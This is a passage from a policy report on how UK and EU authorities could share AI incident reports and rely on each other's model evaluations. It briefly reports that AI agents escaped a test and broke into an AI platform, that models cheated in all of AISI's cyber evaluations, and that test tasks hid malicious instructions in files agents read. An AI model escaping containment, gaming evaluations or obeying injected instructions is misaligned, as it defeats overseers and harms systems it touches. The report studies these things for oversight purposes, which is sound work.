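Trade secrets would mostly be in the root cause analysis, which might describe how the software works. The British regulator would first need to know the product, the version and what went wrong, and most of that is not secret. If it needed the full analysis, the company could consent by ticking a box on the form that lets the authority share the report with named foreign counterparts. A company with worried customers in both countries might well agree, because it would not have to explain the same fault twice.

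Personal data are a smaller obstacle while the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK remain in force. The EU template has fields for the name, email, telephone number and street address of the person who first reported the incident. That person might be an employee of the water company who doesn't want foreign officials to know their identity. The British regulator would seldom need these details, so the Belgian authority could remove them. Medical details of the four patients need more care, but a count and a description of the illness would normally be enough.

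Information about security flaws is harder to share safely. Wei and Heim point out that it can help an attacker, whereas information about a safety hazard generally needs to spread so that others can learn from it. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, while a fault in an AI model's behaviour may be difficult to correct in the model itself. Authorities could therefore report an unpatched flaw only to the other side's cyber security agency, under strict handling rules, and inform a wider group after the repair. But a warning that the pump software misreads its sensors should go immediately to everyone who runs it.

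Evidence for an enforcement case would be the most difficult material to share. If the Belgian authority were preparing to penalise the software company, early disclosure to a foreign regulator could damage the authority's case, and Article 78 would give it a reason to refuse. The company would worry that a British regulator might use a Belgian report to penalise it in England. An arrangement would have to address both concerns. It could let an authority delay sharing during an investigation unless people were in danger, and limit the purposes for which the recipient could use the report.

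### Whether companies would report less

A company that expects its report to reach several governments has more reason to leave things out. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one American survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records, which makes even mandatory reports less useful.

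These findings concern liability in general, not the sharing of reports across borders, and a survey of what physicians say they would do is only weak evidence about software companies. The effect of sharing probably depends on whether the company has to report. The maker of the pump software must tell the Belgian authority about the illnesses even if the report will be shared, so sharing could make its report less detailed but should not stop the company from reporting, unless it is willing to break the law. A developer that tells AISI about a near miss has no such duty and could stop reporting.

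Some of this fear is of being held responsible for real harm. If sharing the Belgian report helped the Kent water company claim compensation from its software supplier, it is hard to see why the law should protect the supplier from that claim. The case for protection is much stronger when a company reports something that hurt nobody.

Under protected reporting, a British regulator that received a Belgian report would promise not to use it as evidence against the company, but could still open its own investigation with its own powers. The EU template goes no further than the Commission's position on the most capable models, which is that a report is not an admission of fault.

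The authorities would find it difficult to make a full promise not to use reports of serious harm as evidence. The EU's reporting duty exists partly to ensure accountability, and few ministers would want to explain why a report about a death could not support a prosecution. Near misses are a better place to start. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that those who report their own near misses should not be punished. Few of these reports are legally required in either regime, so the authorities would also lose little evidence by promising not to use them.

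Anonymous summaries are the other common answer. They work well where many companies sell similar products. For example, British employers could learn what to check for from an Irish summary of an update that made a recruitment program reject one ethnic group, and nobody could easily identify the supplier. But a British regulator could not trace the program either, so the applicants it had rejected in Britain would be no better off. Removing the name would do little to hide who supplied one of the most capable AI models, because only a few companies make them. A summary of an agent escaping a test and breaking into a platform for AI developers would have pointed to OpenAI within hours.

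Authorities could therefore exchange anonymous summaries routinely, so that each side learned about patterns, and reserve full reports for cases in which the company consented or somebody in the other country was in danger. Wei and Heim found a similar division in other industries, where national and international systems concentrate on severe incidents and those that point to larger risks, while local or sector bodies handle the rest. The illnesses in Flanders would justify sending a full report to England immediately, because the same software was still running there.

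Companies also report more willingly when they benefit from it. Wei and Heim note that companies take part in American transport accident investigations partly to get information about the accident. By contrast, some American railway companies left their voluntary reporting scheme because they thought it was ineffective. A developer that agreed to let the authorities exchange its reports might reasonably expect early warning of faults that companies in the other jurisdiction had reported. The authorities would need enough staff to analyse the reports and send those warnings.

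## What parallel reporting in data protection, finance and medicine shows

Companies that operate in both the UK and the EU already report data breaches, bank outages, faulty medical devices and cyber attacks to authorities on each side. They cannot send one report that satisfies both sides in any of these fields, even though the rules for data protection and medical devices are almost the same. In finance the rules differ, but the reporting forms are becoming more similar.

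| Field | EU time limit for the first report | UK time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data breaches | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | From March 2027, 24 hours after deciding that the incident is reportable; for payment firms, 4 hours after detecting it |
| Medical devices | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
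| Essential services and networks | 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours under the pending cyber bill |
| Exploited flaws in digital products | 24 hours | No equivalent duty |

### Data breaches: one rule, two notifications

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a breach of personal data to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The UK kept the regulation as domestic law when it left the EU, including the deadline and the exception. A company that operates in both places can therefore train its staff once and gather one set of facts for each breach.

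It still has to send those facts twice. Inside the EU, a company with offices in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority. That authority is in the country of the company's main establishment and consults the others. The UK belonged to that system until the end of 2020. After attackers stole British Airways customers' data in 2018, the UK's regulator investigated on behalf of every EU authority, and the others approved the £20 million fine it imposed in October 2020. A similar breach today could lead to one investigation in the UK and another in the EU.

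Companies with no office in the EU have the most reporting to do, because they cannot use the lead-authority system. Appointing a representative in one member state does not change this, according to 2023 guidance from the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate. Suppose a retailer in Leeds has a chatbot that shows customers one another's orders, and those affected live in the UK and nine member states. If the breach puts them at risk, the retailer must send ten notifications within three days, under laws that hardly differ.

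In December 2025 the Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK, having found that UK law gives personal data protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It had first extended the old decisions by six months so that it could examine the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new decisions run until 27 December 2031, and the Commission can suspend or repeal them earlier if British protection weakens. Adequacy lets personal data move from the EU to the UK, but it does not give the British regulator a place in the lead-authority system, so the Leeds retailer would have to make the same ten notifications with or without it.

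If the UK copied the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, companies would spend less on legal advice but might still send just as many reports. To reduce the number of reports, the authorities would also have to agree which of them receives a report on behalf of the rest.

Even the matching deadlines may not last. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider Digital Omnibus, separate from the omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026. It would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the authority, and would require a report only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. If the EU adopts that wording, the Leeds retailer might have to report a lower-risk breach only in the UK.

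### Finance: different rules, similar forms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules help firms classify computer-related incidents using numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) currently sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, and many firms have reported them several days after detection. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out new rules that take effect on 18 March 2027. Firms will then have to report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of concluding that an incident threatens one of the regulator's objectives, for example because consumers could suffer "intolerable" harm. The rules do not cover near misses.

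Firms had asked for numerical thresholds like DORA's. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, rejects them in its parallel statement, *PS7/26* (2026), because the same incident can do very different damage at different firms. The FCA describes its rules as broadly aligned with DORA but considers the EU law's scope too different to copy it exactly.

The difference would affect a payments group with one company in London and another in Dublin. Suppose its AI fraud filter starts freezing honest customers' accounts in both cities. The London company has four hours to report after detecting the incident, and has to judge how badly customers could suffer. The Dublin company has four hours to report after classifying the incident as major, and the number of frozen accounts counts towards that classification. The group's staff would have to apply two legal tests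 and send two reports while still trying to unfreeze the accounts.

Within the UK, the two regulators and the Bank of England have ended this kind of duplication by adopting a shared definition of an operational incident, a shared form and a shared online portal. A bank that answers to two of them will report once. For about 90% of FCA-regulated firms, the form has only ten required questions.

The consultation also roughly indicates which parts of a reporting system are easiest to agree on. According to the FCA, almost 90% of the 60 respondents who addressed standard forms supported them, though most had comments. Only about 57% of the 65 who addressed the proposed thresholds supported them, and the regulator then rewrote them. Respondents were mostly the firms that would do the reporting, so the figures show what industry will accept rather than what works best. Internationally, too, authorities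 have converged on forms much faster than on triggers.

### The FIRE format

The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is the common form for finance. The Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. FIRE defines 87 pieces of information, 39 of them optional, in four groups: who is reporting and to whom, what happened, how bad it was, and what caused it. It comes with a machine-readable data model, so a bank's systems could fill in much of a report automatically.

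Each authority that uses FIRE decides which incidents firms must report and how quickly, and can adopt all or only part of the format. An authority that wants full alignment has to include every essential item and add none of its own, because local additions make firms rewrite the same report for each country.

Three of the FIRE fields would be useful for AI. One gives the reporting company's worldwide identification code, so two authorities can tell when their reports concern the same firm. Another lists every authority receiving the report, much like the space for other authorities in the EU's AI template. A third lists the authorities that received earlier reports on the same incident. A firm can send one FIRE report to several authorities at once, but only if they are all at the same stage of the reporting process. For example, a London payments company that owes a first report in one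 country could not also use that report in a country that already expects a final one.

Several countries have adopted FIRE at least in part:

- The UK regulators changed questions in their incident form to match it.
- Singapore's financial regulator built key elements into the template that firms have used since 1 February 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026).
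- India's central bank has adopted it, as Outlook Money's *RBI Adopts Global Incident Reporting Framework To Increase Resilience Against Cyberattacks* reports.
- India's securities regulator aligned its reporting portal with FIRE on 24 August, in a circular from SEBI (2026).

India's securities market is the clearest test of whether a reporting format can spread between countries without shared laws. Outlook Money reports that the regulator kept its existing six-hour and 24-hour deadlines. Firms there must still report far sooner than firms in London, and neither government had to amend its law to suit the other.

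The EU uses its own DORA forms, which it published in February 2025, two months before the Financial Stability Board finished its reporting format, FIRE. The Board compared FIRE with several existing and planned regimes while designing it, so much of the content should overlap. A bank can also keep an internal master report in FIRE and translate it into each authority's form.

It is still uncertain how much work this saves. GFMA (2024), an association of large financial firms, told the Board that the full benefits depended on regulators adopting the format widely and consistently. The Board plans a workshop in 2027 to review experience. Partial adoption could easily save less work than hoped, because a firm facing five forms that share 70% of their questions would still have to complete each one.

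### One diagnostic program in two countries

The UK has chosen to match the EU's deadlines for reporting medical device incidents. The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives a manufacturer two days to report a serious public health threat, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. In June 2025, new regulations cut Great Britain's general limit from 30 days to 15, and its shorter limits for deaths and public health threats also match the EU's. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation under the Windsor Framework, but manufacturers report incidents there to the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, which therefore already handles reports under both sets of rules.

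Suppose hospitals in Leeds and Lille use the same AI program to read chest scans, and an update makes it miss small tumours. In Leeds a patient's cancer spreads unexpectedly before a doctor finds the error. The hospital tells the manufacturer, which has ten days to report to the British regulator.

The malfunction has caused no known harm in Lille, but the manufacturer must still report it there because EU device law, like British law, requires reports of malfunctions that might lead to death or serious harm. The EU therefore already requires a kind of near-miss report for AI in hospitals, although the AI Act has no such duty for AI in recruitment.

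Under a second EU rule, a manufacturer that takes corrective action outside the EU for safety reasons must report it to an EU authority if those reasons also apply to devices sold in the EU. Withdrawing the update in Leeds would therefore trigger a report in the EU even if the manufacturer had judged the malfunction in Lille harmless.

This rule would be useful to copy for AI. A developer that withdrew or restricted a model in one market for safety reasons would have to tell the authority in the other. The UK could impose that duty without the EU's agreement, and would not need an information gateway, because the company itself would send the information. The rule would not catch a company that quietly patched its model and called the change an improvement, so authorities would need to define "safety repair" carefully.

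The two reports on the scanning program would also use the same codes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, publishes codes for what went wrong with a device, what the investigation found and what happened to the patient. The manufacturer would choose the code for an incorrect or imprecise result, and could add one for a delayed diagnosis. An analyst could then add British and French cases together without translation, using only anonymous totals. The codes work less well for causes, because the manufacturer may not know when it first reports whether a wrong result came from the update, an unusual scanner or a doctor who ignored a warning.

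Even though the deadlines, codes and fault are the same, the manufacturer files one report with the British regulator and another with the French. If the missed tumours were mostly in women, it might also have to consider a third report under the AI Act, which from August 2028 will cover breaches of fundamental rights by new medical AI. No British authority would expect an equivalent report.

### Cyber rules and the EU's single platform

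The UK's pending cyber bill would give essential services the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as the EU's NIS2 directive, which also requires a final report after a month. As with data breaches, an incident covered by both regimes would still require two separate reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, comes closer to a single report. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

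According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, the reporting duty covers products made available on the EU market, so manufacturers outside the EU must use the platform too. A Bristol firm that sells cameras with AI image recognition in France and Poland would therefore report an exploited flaw there. One national response team receives the report first and passes it without delay to its counterparts wherever in the EU the product is on sale. The team may hold the report back on security grounds in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission.

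The UK's NCSC is not part of that chain, even if most of the cameras are in British homes. The Bristol firm could tell it voluntarily, but UK law has no matching duty. An arrangement that let the EU teams warn the NCSC about exploited flaws would probably be one of the easier forms of exchange to justify, since an attacker with a working method can use it in both the UK and the EU.

### Could a UK firm use the EU's proposed entry point?

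Besides changing the GDPR's deadline, the Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's rules on critical entities and electronic identification. One attack on a bank can trigger several of these laws, whose demands Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes as "similar but not identical". Double reporting therefore persists even within the EU, whose 27 member states share a legislature.

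The proposal would mostly change where reports go. For NIS2, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the triggers, contents and deadlines for reports would stay the same. ENISA would run the portal and forward each report to the national bodies entitled to it.

AI Act reports are not on the list. DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's trade association, asks lawmakers to add them in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). Without that change, a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network might send a cyber report through the new portal and an AI report through another channel.

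Even the more limited plan has met resistance. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a presentation to national officials, records a technical workshop on 4 February with over 150 participants from the member states. A month later France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). According to the news service Agence Europe, several governments reject a portal under ENISA because it would be complex and might endanger information systems and national security. A store of reports on serious weaknesses across Europe would attract spies. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, proposed that ENISA set up an information point instead, and more than a dozen member states backed this compromise. The information point would presumably direct companies to the right authority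 without taking their reports.

The entry point is not yet law. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated tracker, showed the proposal in negotiations between the Parliament and the Council and last recorded activity on 7 October 2026. The two institutions do not appear to have reached a deal by early December.

If the Commission's version of the portal survives, British firms with duties under the listed EU laws should be able to use it, and some would gain more than their EU competitors. CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, opposes the portal partly for this reason. It argues that NIS2, DORA and the GDPR usually tie a company to the country where it is established, so an EU firm typically has one authority to notify already. The savings would go mainly to a limited number of companies, most of them based outside the EU.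 The Leeds retailer, for example, could send one submission instead of nine, but it would still have to notify the British regulator separately, because the portal would forward reports only to EU authorities.

A single portal for the UK and the EU therefore looks unlikely. EU governments already share the relevant laws, a court and a cyber agency, yet they are reluctant to share a portal with each other. They would probably be no more willing to share one with a country that has left the EU.

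### Where the comparison with AI fails

FIRE spread quickly because it gave authorities a better form for reports they already required. The UK requires no such reports from AI developers, so it could not simply repeat what India and Singapore did.

If many British financial firms depend on a technology company, the Treasury can designate it as a critical third party, and it must then report its own incidents. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects reports from both the supplier and the affected firms, because each will know things that the other does not. If the Treasury designated an AI developer, officials could compare the developer's account with the firms', which the cyber bill would not generally let them do. But the power is meant to protect the financial system, so it would be of little use if an AI agent damaged a hospital.

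The definitions are harder to apply to AI incidents. FIRE defines an operational incident as an event that harms an organisation and prompts it to respond and recover. A bank whose payments stop has an obvious reason to do both, but an employer whose recruitment program rejects one ethnic group has had no outage and may think the program is working well.

The cyber rules have a different gap, because they may not cover break-ins by AI agents. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, no human attacker intended it. If an AI agent broke into a manufacturer's product in this way, the manufacturer could argue that no malicious actor was involved, so it had nothing to report. The Commission could settle this by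 issuing guidance that treats an unauthorised agent in the same way as an intruder.

Medical device law comes closest to handling harms that go unnoticed in individual cases. In both the EU and Great Britain, manufacturers must report a significant rise in minor incidents, even if none of them would be reportable alone. A similar rule for recruitment software could require a report when rejection rates for one group rise sharply after an update. The rule would work only if the supplier had the figures, and often the employer holds them instead.

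Matching reports is also harder in AI. Financial authorities can identify the reporting company by a worldwide code, but neither FIRE nor the device codes would identify the exact model used in a product, and a developer can change that model without changing its name.

Parallel reporting is in one respect easier for AI than for finance, because only a few companies make the most capable models, whereas the FCA has to write rules for thousands of firms of every size. These companies already deal with both the AI Office and AISI. The two bodies could ask them to send the same report to both at once, which would need the companies' consent but no shared portal. That would not help with recruitment programs and other high-risk systems, whose many suppliers include small firms that have never dealt with either body.

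## Whether each side can use the other's model evaluations

A model evaluation is a test meant to find a danger before it causes an incident, for example by telling a model to break into a practice network. AISI and the EU's AI Office want to know much the same things about the same few models, so relying on each other's tests would save both work. AISI has three years of practice, but its early access to models depends on developers' goodwill. The AI Office has legal powers that became enforceable only in August 2026.

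### How AISI gets and tests models

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

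Narayan, the AI minister, described the tests to MPs in July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). They cover cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, where a model escapes human direction. Some of the cyber tests use "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack through many steps. In May a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. It completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

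The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a good deal, but selectively. Its blog has results for named models, comparisons between American and Chinese models, and free software for running evaluations. But when an MP asked in January which companies had provided their latest models, the government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on testing. If AISI has published nothing about a model, an outsider cannot tell whether the model did well, the tests are unfinished or AISI never received it.

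The depth of testing varies too. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had only interim results from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. They may both be right, since AISI could have completed many tests on a model without having time for other tests.

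AISI cannot demand a model or stop its release. A parliamentary question in January was about what the government could do if AISI found that a model was likely to help people build weapons of mass destruction. In its answer, on Parallel Parliament, the government cited laws on particular uses, such as the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. None of those laws would keep the model off the market. Narayan conceded in July that "we cannot stop those models".

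### The American halt to foreign testing

AISI's access depends on American companies, and the US government interrupted it in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official said the administration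 wanted to secure US systems first (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

It is unclear how complete the halt was. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a block on every testing body outside the United States. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, though not Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the US had received. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The reported instruction was a request to two companies, not a legal ban on all developers, although AI developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

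The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it isn't publicly known whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. When asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

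The EU did no better in September. TNW reports that Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, the older Mythos 5.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act puts the main duty to evaluate models on the companies that provide them. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.

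A company that has signed the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to testing it itself. It can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The company includes any available external reports in the model report that it sends to the AI Office.

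The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That means the result should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, be informative about the real world, and be repeatable by others.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either because a company's documents do not show whether it has complied or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined. As of early December, the Office does not appear to have published an evaluation under this power.

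These powers have a territorial limit. The law firm CMS, discussing an earlier Mythos model in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thinks it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its maker blocks in the EU but that somebody uses to hack European systems. When Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, AISI could not compel access, and the AI Office may have had no jurisdiction to do so. The most dangerous models are the most likely to be released this way, so both authorities could fail to evaluate them.

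### Could an AISI result count in the EU today?

A company could not use an AISI result to meet its Article 55 duty, because the Act requires the company to carry out the evaluation. The company could still cite AISI's findings to support its own.

The Code's requirement for external evaluators is more promising. Its criteria do not require an evaluator to be private or based in the EU, and AISI seems to meet them easily. So if AISI tested a model thoroughly before release and agreed to let the company pass on the report, the company could probably count that testing toward the requirement.

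But a company would be unwise to rely on this. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Narayan did not list any tests for the fourth, harmful manipulation, although AISI has studied how models persuade people. AISI also chooses what to test, and may not finish before release. A company that had planned to use AISI for Mythos 5.1 would have had no external evaluation.

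Article 92 gives AISI less of a role. The Commission could appoint AISI staff as experts, but they would have to be independent of AI developers, and a company under investigation would certainly object that AISI has research partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The Commission could more easily use AISI's published findings. Its panel of independent scientific advisers can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, and the panel is free to rely on a British test.

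In the other direction, the UK has no legal test that an EU evaluation must satisfy, so AISI could use one as soon as it received it. Getting one would be harder, because the AI Office may use information it collects through its supervisory powers only for the purposes of the Act. The simplest route is to ask the companies. When the UK next renews its agreements with them, it could request a copy of each model report they send to the AI Office.

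### The network's joint tests

The UK and the EU already test models together. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until 2025), which the UK coordinates. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

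The network has published three joint exercises. The table draws on a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, for the first two and on *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) for the third.

| | First, November 2024 | Second, early 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
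| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests and cyber security | Fraud, leaking sensitive information, hacking |
| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Participants | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Nine: every member except the US |

Korea AISI's main lesson from the first exercise was that the institutes needed to agree on methods. The third exercise shows why, although its design makes it more useful for studying the effect of test settings than differences between testers. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests itself, and the other institutes marked the results in their own languages. For the hacking tests, AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran a common baseline, then each changed different settings. AISI and the AI Office have therefore run the same tests on the same models at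 least once, a better start than they have made on incident reports.

The fraud and leak tests gave each AI agent 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and others were innocent but hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. The agent passed a task if it behaved safely. The stronger model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. Each model was run only once in each language, so a gap of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

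Marking was the largest source of disagreement. Two other AI models and human markers judged each agent's behaviour. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In some cases, an agent started on a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, and the humans failed it but an AI judge passed it. Human markers also disagreed with each other, such as on whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. If the AI Office used an AI judge and AISI used people, they could report quite different pass rates for identical behaviour.

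### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Even if AISI and the AI Office scored tests identically, they could reach different results by testing different versions of a model. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, and a later version completed both ranges in May. No model had completed the second range before. By June, a British result from April would have misled an EU official about what the model could do.

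Results also depend on safeguards. In the July tests that led to unauthorised actions on the internet, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That is the right way to find out what someone who stole the weights could do, but the AI Office could learn little from it about what a paying customer could do.

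The hacking tests measured the effect of several other choices:

- Tasks: on one set of 79 exercises, the first model succeeded in about 68% of attempts. On a harder set of 40 it managed about 11%.
- Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is: raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the first model's average score on the easier set by about 39%. The second model was barely affected, probably because its other settings already limited randomness.
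- Prompts: rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall, although in one variant the second model's success on the easier set fell from about 57% to 51%.
- Tools: when testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents mostly found a way round it. But the second model used about 120 times as much text on the easier set.

Seah and colleagues also found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly helped. In 2026, however, AISI reported that recent models solve more and harder tasks when given more computing power, and that tests run with standard limits therefore understate what the models can do. An institute with a small budget may now rate a model as safer simply because it stopped the test sooner.

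Faults in the tests themselves caused some failures. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of the second model's failed attempts and 13% of the first's. Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so two institutes that treat cheating differently would record different scores for the same run.

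The AI Office and AISI could also interpret the same score differently. For about half of the exercises in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Suppose the AI Office regards a model as able to carry out an attack if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and AISI requires more than five successes. They would then disagree about Mythos Preview, which completed the harder range in three of ten attempts, even if they accepted the same results. I expect most security officials would prefer the lower threshold, since a criminal can try again.

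### What would make results transferable

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises evaluators always to mark outputs in the same way. They may prompt models differently to find the most each one can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, but they should record every change and its effect.

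The guidance is sound, but it covers only ready-made tests that software marks automatically. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results, which make up most of what AISI does and most of what the AI Office would want to know. The network has said it will pay particular attention to agents next.

AISI and the AI Office needn't wait for it. They could agree to publish a short record with every result, listing the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the prompts and tools, the limits on time and computing power, the number of attempts and the marking method. EU officials could then at least tell whether a British result answered their question.

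Shared reference tasks would help more if developers could not see them. A model trained on the questions will score too well, which is a weakness of public tests. Canada's institute suggests that evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking. AISI and the AI Office could hold a common set of hidden tasks, though they would need a confidentiality arrangement to exchange them.

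AISI and the AI Office could also calibrate their evaluations by testing the same open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, the downloaded copy never changes, and neither the US government nor the developer can withdraw it. AISI did something similar in July, when it and CAISI, the US government's testing body, jointly evaluated the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI estimates that on cyber tasks the leading open models match closed models released four to seven months before them, so they are capable enough for this to be worthwhile. If AISI and the AI Office got nearly the same score for an open model, a large gap on a closed one would suggest that they had tested different versions or safeguards.

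Repeat testing would catch much of the rest. Each side could rerun a random sample of the other's tasks and have people check some of the marking. In the third exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Five attempts would therefore be a reasonable minimum for similar tasks, though long attacks by agents may need more.

The two sides would not have to agree on thresholds to use each other's evaluations. AISI could report, for example, that a model completed an attack in three of ten attempts and leave the AI Office to decide whether that was acceptable under EU law.

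### Should UK law require testing?

Lord Tarassenko's amendments to the cyber bill would have given AISI statutory powers, and the government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan argues that the present system works. He told the committee in July that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a law to gain access to models before release. He said the UK was the only country outside the US that could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had earned this access through AISI's expertise. None of the companies is incorporated in the UK or trains its models there, so ministers have little to bargain with if a company refuses. A law would also do nothing about open Chinese models that anybody can download.

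The September halt weakened this argument, because the outcome Narayan relied on turned out to depend on the White House. He has said that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But the halt does not clearly support a law either. A British duty to hand over Mythos 5.1 would have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably have obeyed its own. A duty limited to models on sale in the UK would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

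A law would do more about ordinary gaps in testing. It could bind developers that have no agreement with AISI, and set a minimum testing period so that AISI no longer had to publish interim results from shortened tests. It could also make AISI more accountable by giving it duties to Parliament, which an institute with legal powers would need. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

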